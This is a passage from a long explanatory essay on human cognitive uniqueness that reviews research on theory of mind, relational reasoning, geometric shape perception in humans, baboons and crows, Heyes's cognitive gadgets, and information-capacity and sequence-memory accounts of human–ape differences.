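4. Ann thinks that Ben wants Carl to believe that the shop is shut.

Each of the last three statements can be true while the one before it is false. The shop may be open even though Carl believes it is shut, and Ann may be wrong about what Ben wants. The extra layers also change what it makes sense for Ann to do. If she knew only that Carl was mistaken, she might correct him. Since she thinks Ben wants him to be mistaken, she also has a reason to distrust Ben.

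Psychologists test this ability by telling people a short story about several characters and asking which of two nested statements is true. The limit most often quoted for adults is about five levels, though the number depends partly on whether the researcher counts the participant's own mind as a level. Critics object that people can pass without nesting anything. They may remember the story's wording, or notice that the wrong answer makes a simple mistake about one character. Remembering three separate facts (Ben is up to something, Carl is the target, Ann has noticed) could be enough to answer many of the questions. Whether the true limit is three or six matters little for a comparison with apes, because it is already hard to show that an ape manages two.

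Suddendorf and Corballis found no convincing evidence of mental time travel in other animals. Apes that passed up a modest reward to take a useful tool are a possible counterexample. They may have pictured themselves using the tool later, or the tool may have become attractive because it had led to food before.

Foresight contributes fairly directly to human power, since nobody plants a field without expecting a harvest. Suddendorf and Corballis call the emergence of mental time travel a crucial step towards humans' current success. In the Mindscape podcast episode *Adam Bulley on How Mental Time Travel Makes Us Human*, the psychologist Adam Bulley argues that it is the main thing that makes people recognisably human. It allows them, for example, to make contracts. But Suddendorf and Corballis also compare mental time travel to a theatre, where a play depends on many things working together.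 If mental time travel depends on several mechanisms, an animal could have some of them without the rest, which makes an all-or-none difference between humans and other animals unlikely.

### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind, not just in degree as Darwin claimed. They say animals perceive similarities between things but do not reason about relations between relations as people do.

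An analogy task is meant to test whether a participant can match relations instead of shapes. The participant sees a card with two identical circles and has to match it with either a card with two identical squares or a card with a star and a triangle. Neither option has a circle, so the participant is supposed to choose the squares because both pairs share the relation "same". But an animal might choose correctly by noticing that some cards look more uniform than others, without any concept of a relation.

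A problem about roles is harder to solve in that way. One picture shows a dog chasing a cat, and another shows a cat chasing a mouse. A person asked what in the second picture corresponds to the cat in the first can answer "the cat", because the two look alike, or "the mouse", because both are being chased. Only the second answer requires the person to compare the two chases as wholes and match the roles within them.

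Penn and colleagues describe the human ability in terms of a physical symbol system, which combines and rearranges symbols according to rules. They say humans and animals differ greatly in the *degree* to which they approximate such a system. Although they disagree with Darwin, their wording allows for a mind somewhere in between.

The journal printed replies alongside the article. In one, *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) objected that nobody yet knew which early experiences prepare children for relational thought, and that animals might do better if they had those experiences too. This is a reasonable caution, but it offers no evidence that they would.

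Gentner and Christie (2008) made a stronger reply because they accepted that relational ability is a central reason for human intelligence. But they thought it develops in a feedback cycle with language and other symbol systems. A child who hears "same" used of two cups and then of two shoes has a reason to compare the pairs, and comparing them helps her learn what the word means. Once she knows the word, she can look for sameness elsewhere. As with the wish to share attention, a modest inborn advantage could grow large with practice, so we can't infer the size of the inborn difference from the gap between adult humans and apes.

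Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, was convinced by the evidence that animals do not handle roles and relations as humans do, but asked whether external symbol systems had produced the difference. If they did, people acquire relational reasoning partly from their culture, and it can't also be the inborn capacity that made culture possible.

### A square as a program

In 2022, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, in *Symbols and mental programs*, proposed that humans store patterns as short programs in an internal "language of thought". The programs consist of a few basic instructions, such as "draw" and "turn", and a "repeat" instruction that can apply to other repeats. Three four-sided shapes could look like this:

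- Square: repeat 4 times (draw 3 cm, turn 90°).
- Rectangle: repeat 2 times (draw 5 cm, turn 90°, draw 3 cm, turn 90°).
- Irregular shape: draw, turn, draw, turn, draw, turn, draw, with a new length or angle at every step.

The square takes three numbers to describe, the rectangle five and the irregular shape seven. On this hypothesis, how hard a pattern is to remember depends on its minimum description length, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A regular shape should therefore be easier to remember. A mistake in it should also be easier to notice, because moving one corner of a square produces a shape that needs a longer program, while an irregular shape with a moved corner needs a program about as long as before.

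Dehaene and colleagues describe a study in which children and adults had to remember a sequence of eight positions around an octagon. People can usually hold only five or six unrelated positions in mind, and participants made errors more than half the time on sequences without a pattern. They did much better when the positions traced squares, rectangles or zigzags, and they could often predict the rest of a pattern after three to five positions. Preschoolers did this too, as did Mundurucu speakers in the Amazon with little or no schooling. Two squares in a row form a nested pattern, because the four-step repetition that traces a square is itself repeated.

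Brain scans supported the idea that this ability is separate from ordinary language. When people followed such sequences with their eyes, the active areas overlapped with those used in mental arithmetic, while the classical language areas were inactive or less active than usual.

### Finding the odd shape out

Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, tested the idea with a task that needs no words. Participants saw six four-sided shapes on a screen and had to touch the odd one out. Five were the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and the sixth was that shape with its bottom right corner moved by a fixed distance. The 11 basic shapes ranged from a square to a quadrilateral with no equal sides, parallel sides or right angles.

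Just over 600 French adults took the test online. Their error rate rose as the shapes became less regular, from 7 per cent on the easiest shape to 42 per cent on the hardest. The same effect appeared in 28 kindergarten children, 156 first-graders and 22 unschooled adults from the Himba, a herding people in northern Namibia. The Himba have a word for a circle but describe a triangle with a phrase such as "the angular thing with three angles", so the effect does not seem to depend on having names for shapes.

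The team also trained 26 baboons to find the odd one out among other kinds of picture. Collège de France's *Humans have a unique sense of geometry* (2021), a summary of the study, reports that 11 of them reached the level of the kindergarten children. Even after more than 8,000 trials with the quadrilaterals, they chose wrongly about half the time. They did much better than guessing, which would be wrong five times out of six, but no better on regular shapes than on irregular ones.

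Sablé-Meyer and colleagues then compared these errors with the predictions of two computer models. One was a neural network for recognising images, which processed a square much as it would a face or a flower. The other listed each shape's properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, and compared the lists. The first model predicted the baboons' errors, and the second predicted those of educated adults. The errors of the preschoolers and the Himba fitted a mixture of the two. In a lecture, *Perception des quadrilatères et singularité de l’espèce humaine en géométrie*, Dehaene (2024) adds that the second model fits children's answers better as they go through school. An all-or-none capacity should not produce such mixed and gradually changing results, unless children have it from the start and come to rely on it over time.

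Dehaene rejects the objection that baboons do worse because they see fewer squares than people do. He says the baboons lived among more straight edges and right angles than the Himba did, and had thousands of practice trials. His team also trained the neural network to label the 11 shapes. It learned to label them perfectly, but its predictions for the odd-one-out task did not change.

The experiment is better evidence that humans see shapes in a peculiar way than that they use mental programs. A list of properties has nothing nested in it, so the success of the list model does not show that people see a square by running a recursive program. Symbols do not seem to be necessary either. Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, gave the task to newer networks, and by Dehaene's account one large vision network with no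 built-in list of properties predicted human behaviour relatively well. The experiment also compared humans with baboons, which are monkeys rather than apes, and chimpanzees could in principle do better. Dehaene and colleagues say that a firmer conclusion about recursive languages in other animals will need more experiments, including some on chimpanzees.

### Crows, and another look at the monkeys

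In *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025) gave a version of the test to two carrion crows. The birds first learned to peck the odd one out among stars, crescents and other figures, but had never had to tell quadrilaterals apart. In their first 60 trials with quadrilaterals, one bird was right 48 per cent of the time and the other 57 per cent, where chance was 17 per cent. Over the following sessions, both did better on the more regular shapes, even in the first half of testing. They improved little with practice, so they probably did not learn the effect during the test.

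Two birds are a small sample, although each completed hundreds of trials and showed the effect separately. The comparison with the baboons is less secure because the two species were trained and tested differently. Schmidbauer and colleagues moved the corner by 75 per cent of the average distance between corners for the crows, whereas the baboons had to spot a shift of 33 per cent. The crows also had to meet a stricter standard in training. Perhaps baboons would show the effect on an easier test.

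The crows' ability may have evolved separately, like vocal learning in songbirds, so it does not refute a claim about humans and apes. But it does create a problem for using this test as a sign of human mental programs. Either crows have such programs too, and having them does not lead to anything like human technology, or an animal can favour regular shapes without them.

Li, Boni and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity in geometric intuition between humans and monkeys*, challenge the baboon result more directly. They taught four macaques and four baboons to look at a shape and choose its match from a pair, and gave the same task to American preschoolers and to Tsimane' adults in Bolivia. They also reanalysed the 2021 baboon data trial by trial, whereas the original analysis used averages. In both data sets, the list of geometric properties helped predict the monkeys' choices. In the 2021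 data, the list's weight in the statistical model was 0.62 for the baboons, 0.65 for the preschoolers and 1.06 for the Himba adults.

A right angle remains a right angle when a shape is turned, so an animal that recognises a shape in any orientation will behave *as if* it were using the list of geometric properties. Li and colleagues therefore do not conclude that baboons count right angles. When they turned all the shapes upright before giving them to an image-recognition network, it predicted behaviour nearly as well as the list did. The list still explained a little more, but for both monkeys and humans. Li and colleagues suggest that people may simply be better at holding a whole shape in mind and turning it.

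Two members of the team, Cantlon and Piantadosi, defend the rival information-capacity account, and the two models' predictions are so similar that the models are hard to tell apart. Humans were also more accurate throughout. Still, a result that changes this much with the method of analysis cannot support a strong claim of human uniqueness.

### One capacity or several?

All three theories credit people with mental structures that have slots, and with the ability to fill a slot with another structure. A belief can fill the slot in "Ben wants …", a relation can be one term of a comparison, and a repeat can go inside a repeat. An earlier chapter by Dehaene, *Human Singularity and Symbolic Tree Structures*, examined the idea that a single capacity for nested symbolic structures lies behind language, mathematics, music, tool use and theory of mind. *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks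 Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023) also suggests a connection between the shape experiments and relational reasoning. According to its title, networks designed to work with relations reproduced the human preference for regular shapes.

Yet the tasks require different abilities. Matching a pair of circles to a pair of squares involves two fixed levels of structure, so it doesn't require the ability to nest things indefinitely. Representing a single square requires repetition, but not repetition within repetition. Planning for Friday's dinner requires memories of past events, unlike spotting a crooked rectangle. An animal could therefore succeed at one task and fail at the others, even if all of them involve structures with slots.

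By 2022, Dehaene and colleagues had moved from proposing a single faculty to proposing several internal languages that follow similar principles but run on separate brain circuits. They mentioned theory of mind and planning only as further domains that might have their own circuits. The newer proposal fits the brain scans, but it complicates the idea of a threshold. Either one biological change gave several circuits the same new ability, or each circuit acquired it separately, in which case there was no single step.

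The timing is also a problem for the power claim. Dehaene and colleagues treat the ability to draw a zigzag as a sign of what sets humans apart, and point to zigzags that *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, cut into a shell in Java about 540,000 years ago. If those marks came from mental programs, our ancestors had this capacity more than half a million years before anyone farmed or built a city.

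## The case for culturally inherited ways of thinking

The long delay between the zigzags on the Java shell and the first cities would be less puzzling if humans had still been acquiring new ways of thinking in between. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) argues that they were, and that most of these new ways of thinking came from culture. The précis summarises her 2018 book and was published with criticisms from other researchers. She uses reading as her model. People began to write only 5,000 to 6,000 years ago, too recently for genes to have adapted the brain to print, yet literate adults have brain mechanisms dedicated to reading, which they acquired by being taught. Heyes thinks children acquire imitation, mindreading and language in a similar way.

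Researchers who study cultural evolution usually ask how beliefs, tools and techniques spread. Heyes argues that people also inherit ways of thinking from their culture. She compares the beliefs, tools and techniques to grain, and the ways of thinking to the mills that process it. Learning to read, for example, gives a child a new way to take in facts about any subject, whereas a history book adds only facts about Rome. Parents and teachers pass on this mechanism through demonstration, correction and encouragement rather than direct copying, until the child's brain processes print roughly as theirs do.

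Heyes has since extended the idea to norms in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, where she opposes the view that people genetically inherit special mechanisms for handling rules. She defines normative behaviour as complying with rules, enforcing them and commenting on them. Tomasello reports that three-year-olds correct someone who plays a game differently. On Heyes's view, they could have learned this from adults who correct them.

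### What the genes supply

Heyes thinks genetic evolution made humans friendlier than their primate ancestors and more attentive to one another, so newborns are not blank slates. Part of the evidence for friendliness is that human skulls became more feminine in shape over the last 200,000 years, as expected if selection favoured weaker effects of male hormones and less aggression. When children and strangers tolerate each other, children can learn from many people besides their mothers.

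Newborns turn their heads for longer to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down. They also suck harder to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds of similar pitch. Slight biases like these can have large effects. If looking at faces brings smiles, and looking where a person looks usually leads to something interesting, ordinary reward learning will teach an infant to follow people's eyes, even if she has no inborn understanding of what seeing is.

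Heyes also allows for stronger general abilities in humans than in other apes. One is associative learning, or learning which events go together. She expects humans to form associations faster and to form more of them at once. The others are executive functions, such as holding information in mind and suppressing impulses. The front part of the brain, which supports these functions, is disproportionately large in humans compared with chimpanzees and has more connections with older brain areas. This part of her theory resembles the information-capacity account.

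### How a child could learn to imitate

To imitate someone, a person has to match what they see to movements of their own body. A boy who copies men standing with their hands behind their backs cannot see his own hands, and what he feels in his arms doesn't resemble what he sees. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. Many have concluded that humans are born with a mechanism that solves it, but Heyes thinks associative learning can solve it in a few steps.

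1. A baby closes her hand and watches it close. The command to move and the sight of the movement occur together, and her brain links them.
2. She cannot watch her own face, but her father smiles back when she smiles. She makes one smile while seeing another, so her brain links those too. Mirrors, and games in which people move together, provide more pairings.
3. The links work in both directions. Seeing someone smile now activates her own command to smile, which makes it possible for her to copy the smile, though she need not.
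4. Later she watches a dance made of familiar movements in an unfamiliar order. General mechanisms for learning sequences store the order she sees, and the links turn it into a series of movements that she can practise.

On this account, a child can copy a new dance for much the same reason that she can understand a new sentence made of familiar words. Heyes thinks humans imitate better than apes mainly because they have mirrors, dances and parents who copy their babies, and less because they learn faster.

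If imitation depends on learned links, new experience should change it. Adults do not usually imitate robots. In an experiment that Heyes cites, people briefly practised making a movement each time a robot made a similar one, and afterwards they imitated robots as much as they imitated other people. Other researchers have had people practise mismatched movements, such as moving the little finger when they see an index finger move. This training can abolish automatic imitation or even reverse it, so that seeing one movement prompts the other.

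Learned links should also be specific to parts of the body. People who had watched someone press keys in a complicated order could reproduce the sequence with their fingers in the same positions as the model's, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs.

These experiments, mostly with adults, show that experience can change imitation, but they do not directly show how it develops in infancy. Heyes accepts this, but replies that her theory predicts the results, which are hard to explain if imitation depends on an inborn device. A reply by Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel, though meant as support, exposes a weakness in her argument. They pointed out that training also changes executive functions, including how readily people switch between tasks, and suggested that these must be gadgets too. Heyes found this plausible, but one could equally conclude that training can alter a mechanism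 whatever its origin.

### Do newborns imitate?

Newborns are a better test because they have had almost no chance to form the links. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copied facial expressions and hand movements, and this became the main evidence for an inborn device. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues published a much larger study that followed infants over time and, as Heyes reports, found no imitation of any of the 11 gestures tested.

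An earlier review by Elizabeth Ray and Heyes had already raised doubts about whether newborns imitate. According to *Enactivism and neonatal imitation*, the review examined 37 experiments on 17 gestures. It found no support for imitation of eight gestures and mixed results for another eight, so sticking out the tongue was the only gesture with consistent support. Babies may stick out their tongues at anything that excites them, so even this result might not be evidence of imitation.

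In *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, however, Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) analysed film of 42 newborns frame by frame and reported that they imitated tongue, head and finger movements. The evidence overall now leans against newborn imitation but does not rule it out. If newborns do match a few gestures, the theory of learned links cannot fully explain imitation, but a few inborn matches would not explain how a child copies a dance.

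### Learning to read minds

Most children begin to pass false-belief tests between the ages of three and five. Heyes thinks they learn this kind of mindreading from people who talk to them about what others think and want. Some researchers see signs of an inborn mechanism in the specialised brain areas for mindreading and in the partly genetic basis of autism, which impairs it. Heyes answers that reading also has specialised brain areas and that dyslexia is also partly genetic. Since reading is a product of culture, neither kind of evidence can rule out that mindreading is one too.

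The psychologist Ian Apperly doubted the comparison between mindreading and reading because mindreading has no code like the one that links letters to sounds, and people can think about the beliefs of someone dead or imaginary, who gives no signs. He thinks children mostly learn which facts matter for working out what someone believes. Heyes did not dispute this, and Apperly's view still gives culture a large role.

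Some evidence for learning comes from differences in children's conversations and company. Deaf signers in Nicaragua whose language had few words for mental states did worse on a false-belief test than signers ten years younger whose version of the language had more. In *A Reciprocal and Dynamic Development Model for the Effects of Siblings*, children who cooperated more with their mother and older sibling at 33 months did better on false-belief tests at 40 months. That result is harder to interpret, since a child who speaks well might find both cooperation and the tests easier.

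If children learn mindreading from their culture, those in different places should learn it at different times. Heyes cites a study by Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble in which Samoan children passed false-belief tests markedly later than usual. The psychologist Marco Del Giudice replied in a commentary that some delays may come from the tests, as Mayer and Träuble noted in a follow-up.

The order of learning also varies. Children in the United States and Australia usually grasp that two people can have different beliefs before they grasp that someone who has not looked in a box doesn't know what is in it. In China and Iran, children tend to learn these in the reverse order. Del Giudice observes that only two of the five standard tasks typically change places. *Genetic contribution to 'theory of mind' in adolescence* takes the broad consistency across cultures as a hint that mindreading may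 be partly heritable. But a consistent order need not have a genetic cause. Children everywhere learn addition before multiplication because multiplication builds on addition.

### What twins can show

Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Heritability is the proportion of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. Where r is the correlation between twins' scores, a rough estimate is:

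heritability = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

If identical twins are no more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, the estimate of genetic influence on it is zero. Heyes cites such a result for mindreading from a study of five-year-olds by Claire Hughes and her colleagues. Del Giudice objects that Heyes left out part of the result. The researchers found no genetic influence specific to mindreading, but genes connected with verbal ability accounted for about 15 per cent of the differences in mindreading between children.

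Other estimates vary widely. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* lists 67 per cent for 119 pairs of three-year-olds, 15 per cent for 1,116 pairs of five-year-olds and 12 per cent for more than 600 pairs of nine-year-olds. The decline might mean experience matters more as children get older, but the highest figure comes from by far the smallest sample. For imitation in two-year-olds, Del Giudice cites estimates of 30 and 45 per cent. Heyes had reported that one of these studies found no difference between the two kinds of twins, and she admitted the mistake.

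Heritability is weak evidence about whether people learn an ability. Interest in chess and aptitude for it are 40 to 50 per cent heritable, although chess is plainly a cultural invention. Conversely, almost everyone is born with ten fingers for genetic reasons, yet accidents cause most of the differences in how many fingers adults have. Heyes agreed that twin studies have limited value here, and said that her case for imitation rests on the experiments.

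### Signs of mindreading in infants

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that infants expected an adult to search for an object where she wrongly believed it to be. Victoria Southgate and her colleagues then reported that two-year-olds looked ahead to the place where a person with a false belief was about to search. Apes have since passed a similar test. If infants and apes do represent false beliefs, they cannot have learned to do so from conversations about minds, which they do not understand.

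Heyes offers two other explanations. Infants may react to the colours, shapes and movements in front of them without representing anyone's thoughts. Or they may have a fast, simple system for tracking mental states, separate from the one adults use to think deliberately about a person's beliefs. She cites evidence that a demanding second task disrupts deliberate mindreading but not the automatic kind. Heyes concedes quite a lot with the second explanation, because it means that some mindreading develops without instruction and only the deliberate form is a gadget.

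The results with two-year-olds have not replicated well. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce them with 48 two- to three-year-olds and again with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half the children looked ahead to the right place even when they did not have to take a belief into account, so their failures on the test show little about how they understand beliefs.

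Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, including Baillargeon, then designed and ran a simpler study in many laboratories. They report in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) that the eye movements of 703 adults differed depending on whether a person knew something. The eye movements of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not, although toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions. The study compared knowledge with ignorance, so it did not test false belief.

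Toddlers may also need a better reason to think about other minds than these tests give them. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, points out that most of the tests show a stranger looking for an object, and even adults rarely care what such a person believes. Beliefs matter more when someone throws away a bag with another person's lunch in it, because this is cruel if she knew about the lunch and a mistake if she didn't. Fourteen-month-olds in one of Tomasello's experiments seemed to know which toy was new to an adult they had been playing with. The failed replications therefore remove a good deal of the evidence against Heyes, but they are not much evidence that toddlers learn mindreading from conversation.

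### How fast children learn to talk

Children learn to speak in sentences without lessons, well before most of them can read. Many linguists also make the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules of grammar without innate knowledge of language. Heyes, who says she writes about language as an outsider, had expected to find clear evidence that language was an instinct, but she came to favour the view that it is a culturally inherited gadget.

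She replies that adults often correct children's grammatical mistakes and that children use the corrections. She also cites computer simulations in which general sequence learning handled complex grammar in a human-like way without built-in rules for language. She argues against a special period for learning grammar in childhood, citing evidence that people's command of a second language depends on their years of exposure, not on whether they began before puberty. She makes an exception for the sound system.

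These replies are more about whether children can learn grammar than how quickly they do it. The comparison with reading probably exaggerates the problem, though. Children hear speech for much of every day from birth, whereas reading lessons take up a few hours a week. Correction is a less convincing explanation of their speed, because explicit teaching is comparatively rare in small traditional societies, as Rita McNamara and Tia Neha note, and children there still learn to talk.

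Heyes's account of mindreading does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because even if grammar were inborn, children could learn about minds by using it in conversation. But her account does appear to conflict with Tomasello's view that children must understand a speaker's intentions before they can learn words. Heyes adopts the philosopher Richard Moore's answer that a child can start communicating with only a basic grasp of what other people are doing and want, and some record of what those people have seen. Tomasello thinks apes have these abilities too.

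### The first gadgets

Today's children learn from people who already have the gadgets, but the first people to acquire them had no such teachers. Charles Rathkopf and Daniel Dennett pointed out a circularity in Heyes's theory. Culture can accumulate only if people copy the right models accurately. Heyes thinks people do this with conscious rules, such as copying the boat builder with the most boats, but she also thinks culture produced those rules. Rathkopf and Dennett suggested that earlier people followed rules they only half understood. These could have supported a less reliable kind of cultural evolution, which then produced better rules. Heyes accepted that intermediate forms probably existed, but asked for versions that researchers could test.

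Lindsey Powell proposed a different way out of the circle. Parents copy their babies because they enjoy it, and people tend to like those who copy them. Infants would therefore get the experience they need to learn to imitate even in a community with no traditions worth passing on, and a community that had lost its culture would soon be imitating again. Imitation would then be the starting point for culture. Heyes found the proposal very interesting but objected that many of the studies behind it did not check whether people like being copied or simply like getting a response. Powell's proposal is easier to believe as an account of how culture began, because it does not require culture to produce one of its own preconditions.

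Once gadgets exist, they can improve. Heyes imagines two groups, one of which can imitate a wider range of whole-body movements. Its members learn to stalk animals and throw spears more accurately, and dancing together makes them more cooperative. The group does well and attracts new members or founds more new groups, so its way of imitating spreads without genetic change. Del Giudice calls this part of the theory speculative and asks why selection would not have favoured genes that made such skills easier to learn, since a child who needed less teaching would have had an advantage. Heyes looked for signs of this, such as faster learning under natural conditions than unnatural ones, and found none. She suggests that useful gadgets have to change too fast for genetic evolution to follow.

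Del Giudice also complains that Heyes sets up a choice between inborn instincts and learned gadgets. Newborns prefer sweet tastes to bitter ones, but adult tastes in food take years to learn, and mindreading might combine instinct and learning in the same way. In her response, Heyes describes gadgets and instincts as the ends of a continuum, with imitation and mindreading near the gadget end. This makes her theory more plausible but harder to refute.

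### How small an inborn difference?

Heyes can accept the uniqueness claim for adults, with an exception for rudimentary gadgets in other animals, but she thinks humans and apes differ little at birth. She rejects the all-or-none claim. On the power claim, she credits the gadgets together, not any one of them, with making human lives so unusual.

Reading shows that people can differ greatly in what they are able to do without any inborn difference. If one of two identical twins grows up in a town with a library and the other in a place where nobody reads, the first can learn from thousands of people she will never meet. Humans and chimpanzees, however, do differ from birth. Warneken's three chimpanzees had grown up among people and still did not try to re-engage a partner who stopped taking part. The inborn difference may be modest, but it must be enough to determine who benefits from a human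 upbringing.

Heyes's dates leave the size of that difference uncertain. She suggests that the gadgets began to evolve about 250,000 years ago, after changes in climate had altered human populations, and that the genetic starting equipment was already in place. Yet the changes in skull shape that she cites as evidence of greater tolerance fall within the last 200,000 years. If they reflect genetic change, human temperament was still evolving genetically while the gadgets were developing culturally, and it is difficult to say how much each process contributed.

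## The case for gradual change

Heyes allows that humans may be born with better memory and faster learning than apes, but she thinks culture explains most of the difference between human and ape minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi think this inborn general advantage largely explains why human thinking is unusual. They argue that genetic changes increased the whole mind's information capacity, meaning how much it can store and share among its systems. They suggest that these changes increased the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. That number depends partly on how long the brain produces neurons before birth, a period that is longer in humans than in other primates. Evolution could therefore have raised capacity by prolonging an existing process, without adding a new circuit for grammar or shared attention.

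### A confound in the evidence

A confound is a second difference between two groups that could explain a result by itself. When apes do worse than children on a test of relational reasoning, the cause may be a confound rather than poor relational reasoning, because the test also requires them to pay attention, work out what earns a reward and remember earlier trials. If humans do all of this better, they will outscore apes on almost any test, whether or not they have a special ability. Cantlon and Piantadosi complain that supporters of special abilities have mostly ignored these general differences.

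One of their examples shows how large the general differences can be. An animal sees three wooden objects and finds food if it tips over the odd one out. The number of trials needed to reach 90 per cent correct was:

| Learners | Trials |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3 to 5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |

Nobody thinks humans evolved a special ability to pick out odd wooden blocks, so Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the gap to general learning. If a test of some supposedly unique human ability were just as hard to learn, and a researcher stopped it after 1,000 trials, the children would have passed and the chimpanzees would have failed. It would look as if chimpanzees lacked the ability, even though about 1,200 more trials would have brought them to 90 per cent.

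But the gap in learning speed also has confounds. Preschoolers know words such as "different" and have played games with rules. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the human advantage on such tasks, and Heyes would expect a human upbringing to explain more of it. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the advantage is genetic.

Cantlon and Piantadosi make the same argument about grammar. They describe a project in which a child and a bonobo both learned, from three months old, to use a symbol keyboard and follow spoken English. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 morphemes (units of meaning; "cats" has two) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. Yet the bonobo understood sentences much longer than his own, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from the same request with the nouns swapped. He had trouble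 with long sentences and with pairs of objects, as in "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

Cantlon and Piantadosi think the bonobo could not keep enough items in mind. A defender of Merge could reply that "the peas and the sweet potatoes" is a phrase made of phrases, so an animal without Merge should fail on it too. Saying only the names of two vegetables to him would help to separate the two explanations. If he often forgot one, his difficulty would lie in memory rather than grammar.

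### Children and other species

If the capacity account is right, other animals should have some success at whatever people consider uniquely human. In one study that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned by watching others how to open a puzzle box in one or two stages, but only children aged three and four copied a three-stage solution. This partial success is evidence against an all-or-none difference in social learning. But Heyes and the supporters of convergence also expect it, so it does not favour capacity over other gradual accounts.

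Humans should also do better on simple tasks that don't involve language or social life. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. In a test of memory for lists, monkeys forgot about three times as fast as humans, and pigeons about three times as fast as monkeys. Chimpanzees sometimes come closer to human performance. After a year of practice at touching briefly flashed numerals in order, they performed within the human range with five numerals, but with six they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for humans.

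Children's development offers some support for a general limit. As children grow, they get faster at mental arithmetic, rotating shapes in their heads, searching their memories and making simple movements, and all these speeds follow a similar curve. Among three- to five-year-olds, the ability to combine several relations accounted for 80 per cent of the age-related differences in false-belief scores. One way to measure that ability is to tell a child that Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, and ask whether Ann is taller than Carl. This question doesn't involve anyone's thoughts, so the result suggests that mindreading depends partly on a more general skill. But better language could have improved both abilities.

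Cantlon and Piantadosi also argue that a mind can detect many rules only if it can hold about four items at once, which they think children become able to do between the ages of three and five. Elsewhere they cite a developmental scheme in which children grasp relations among four items only at age 11, so it is unclear which change in children's thinking they want greater capacity to explain.

### Memory for the order of events

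Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, make the narrower proposal that animals are bad at remembering the order of arbitrary sequences, such as a red light followed by a green one. Songbirds remember the order of notes in a song, but Ghirlanda and colleagues attribute this to a specialised adaptation. Much of human thought depends on order. Someone who forgets whether a noise came before or after the prey fled, for example, cannot tell whether the noise scared it away.

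One analysis covered 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In one task, pigeons had to respond to light A followed by light B, but not to AA, BA or BB. The pigeons took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85 per cent correct, while people passed 95 per cent within 25. In another experiment, pigeons learned to tell BAB from AAA in about 300 trials but made almost no progress in telling BAB from AAB over about 2,000. The lights and the procedure were the same, so the difficulty must have come from the order.

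Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest that an animal keeps only a fading trace of each stimulus and no record of their order. The strength of a trace, m, lies between 0 and 1 and changes at these rates:

Rate of change while the stimulus is present = r_up × (1 − m)

Rate of change while it is absent = −r_down × m

The constants r_up and r_down set how fast traces grow and fade. Suppose that each light closes 80 per cent of the gap between its trace and 1, and that a trace halves while the other light is on. After AB, the trace of A has risen to 0.8 and fallen to 0.4, while the trace of B stands at 0.8. If we plot the two traces as coordinates, we can measure how far each sequence lies from AB:

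| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

The closer two sequences are, the harder they should be to tell apart. An animal should therefore confuse AB most often with BB and least often with AA, and the experiments found this pattern. Across 68 sets of data, the model's average error was 5.9 per cent, although Ghirlanda and colleagues had fitted its constants to the same data. An animal that remembered "A first, B second" would find all three comparisons about equally easy, as people seem to.

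None of those experiments had tested the idea on apes. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) gave four bonobos the AB task. A screen turned blue and then yellow, or the reverse, or showed the same colour twice. One button earned food after AB and the other after any other sequence. After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos were still close to guessing, with average scores of 46 to 52 per cent on the four sequences in the last block. Five students doing nearly the same task averaged 79 per cent after about 22 trials.

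One bonobo, Kanzi, looks like an exception because he scored between 61 and 63 per cent on every sequence over the whole experiment, but he could have got that score without remembering any order. The researchers repeated a sequence after each mistake until the animal got it right, and they included the repeats in the score. An animal that guessed, and switched buttons whenever it was wrong, would need one press for half the sequences and two for the rest, so two out of every three presses would be correct.

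Yet Kanzi had also learned to follow spoken English, and *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* cites evidence that he could tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", which differ only in word order. An ape can apparently use order when it carries a familiar meaning, so the difficulty with coloured screens may be partly due to the task.

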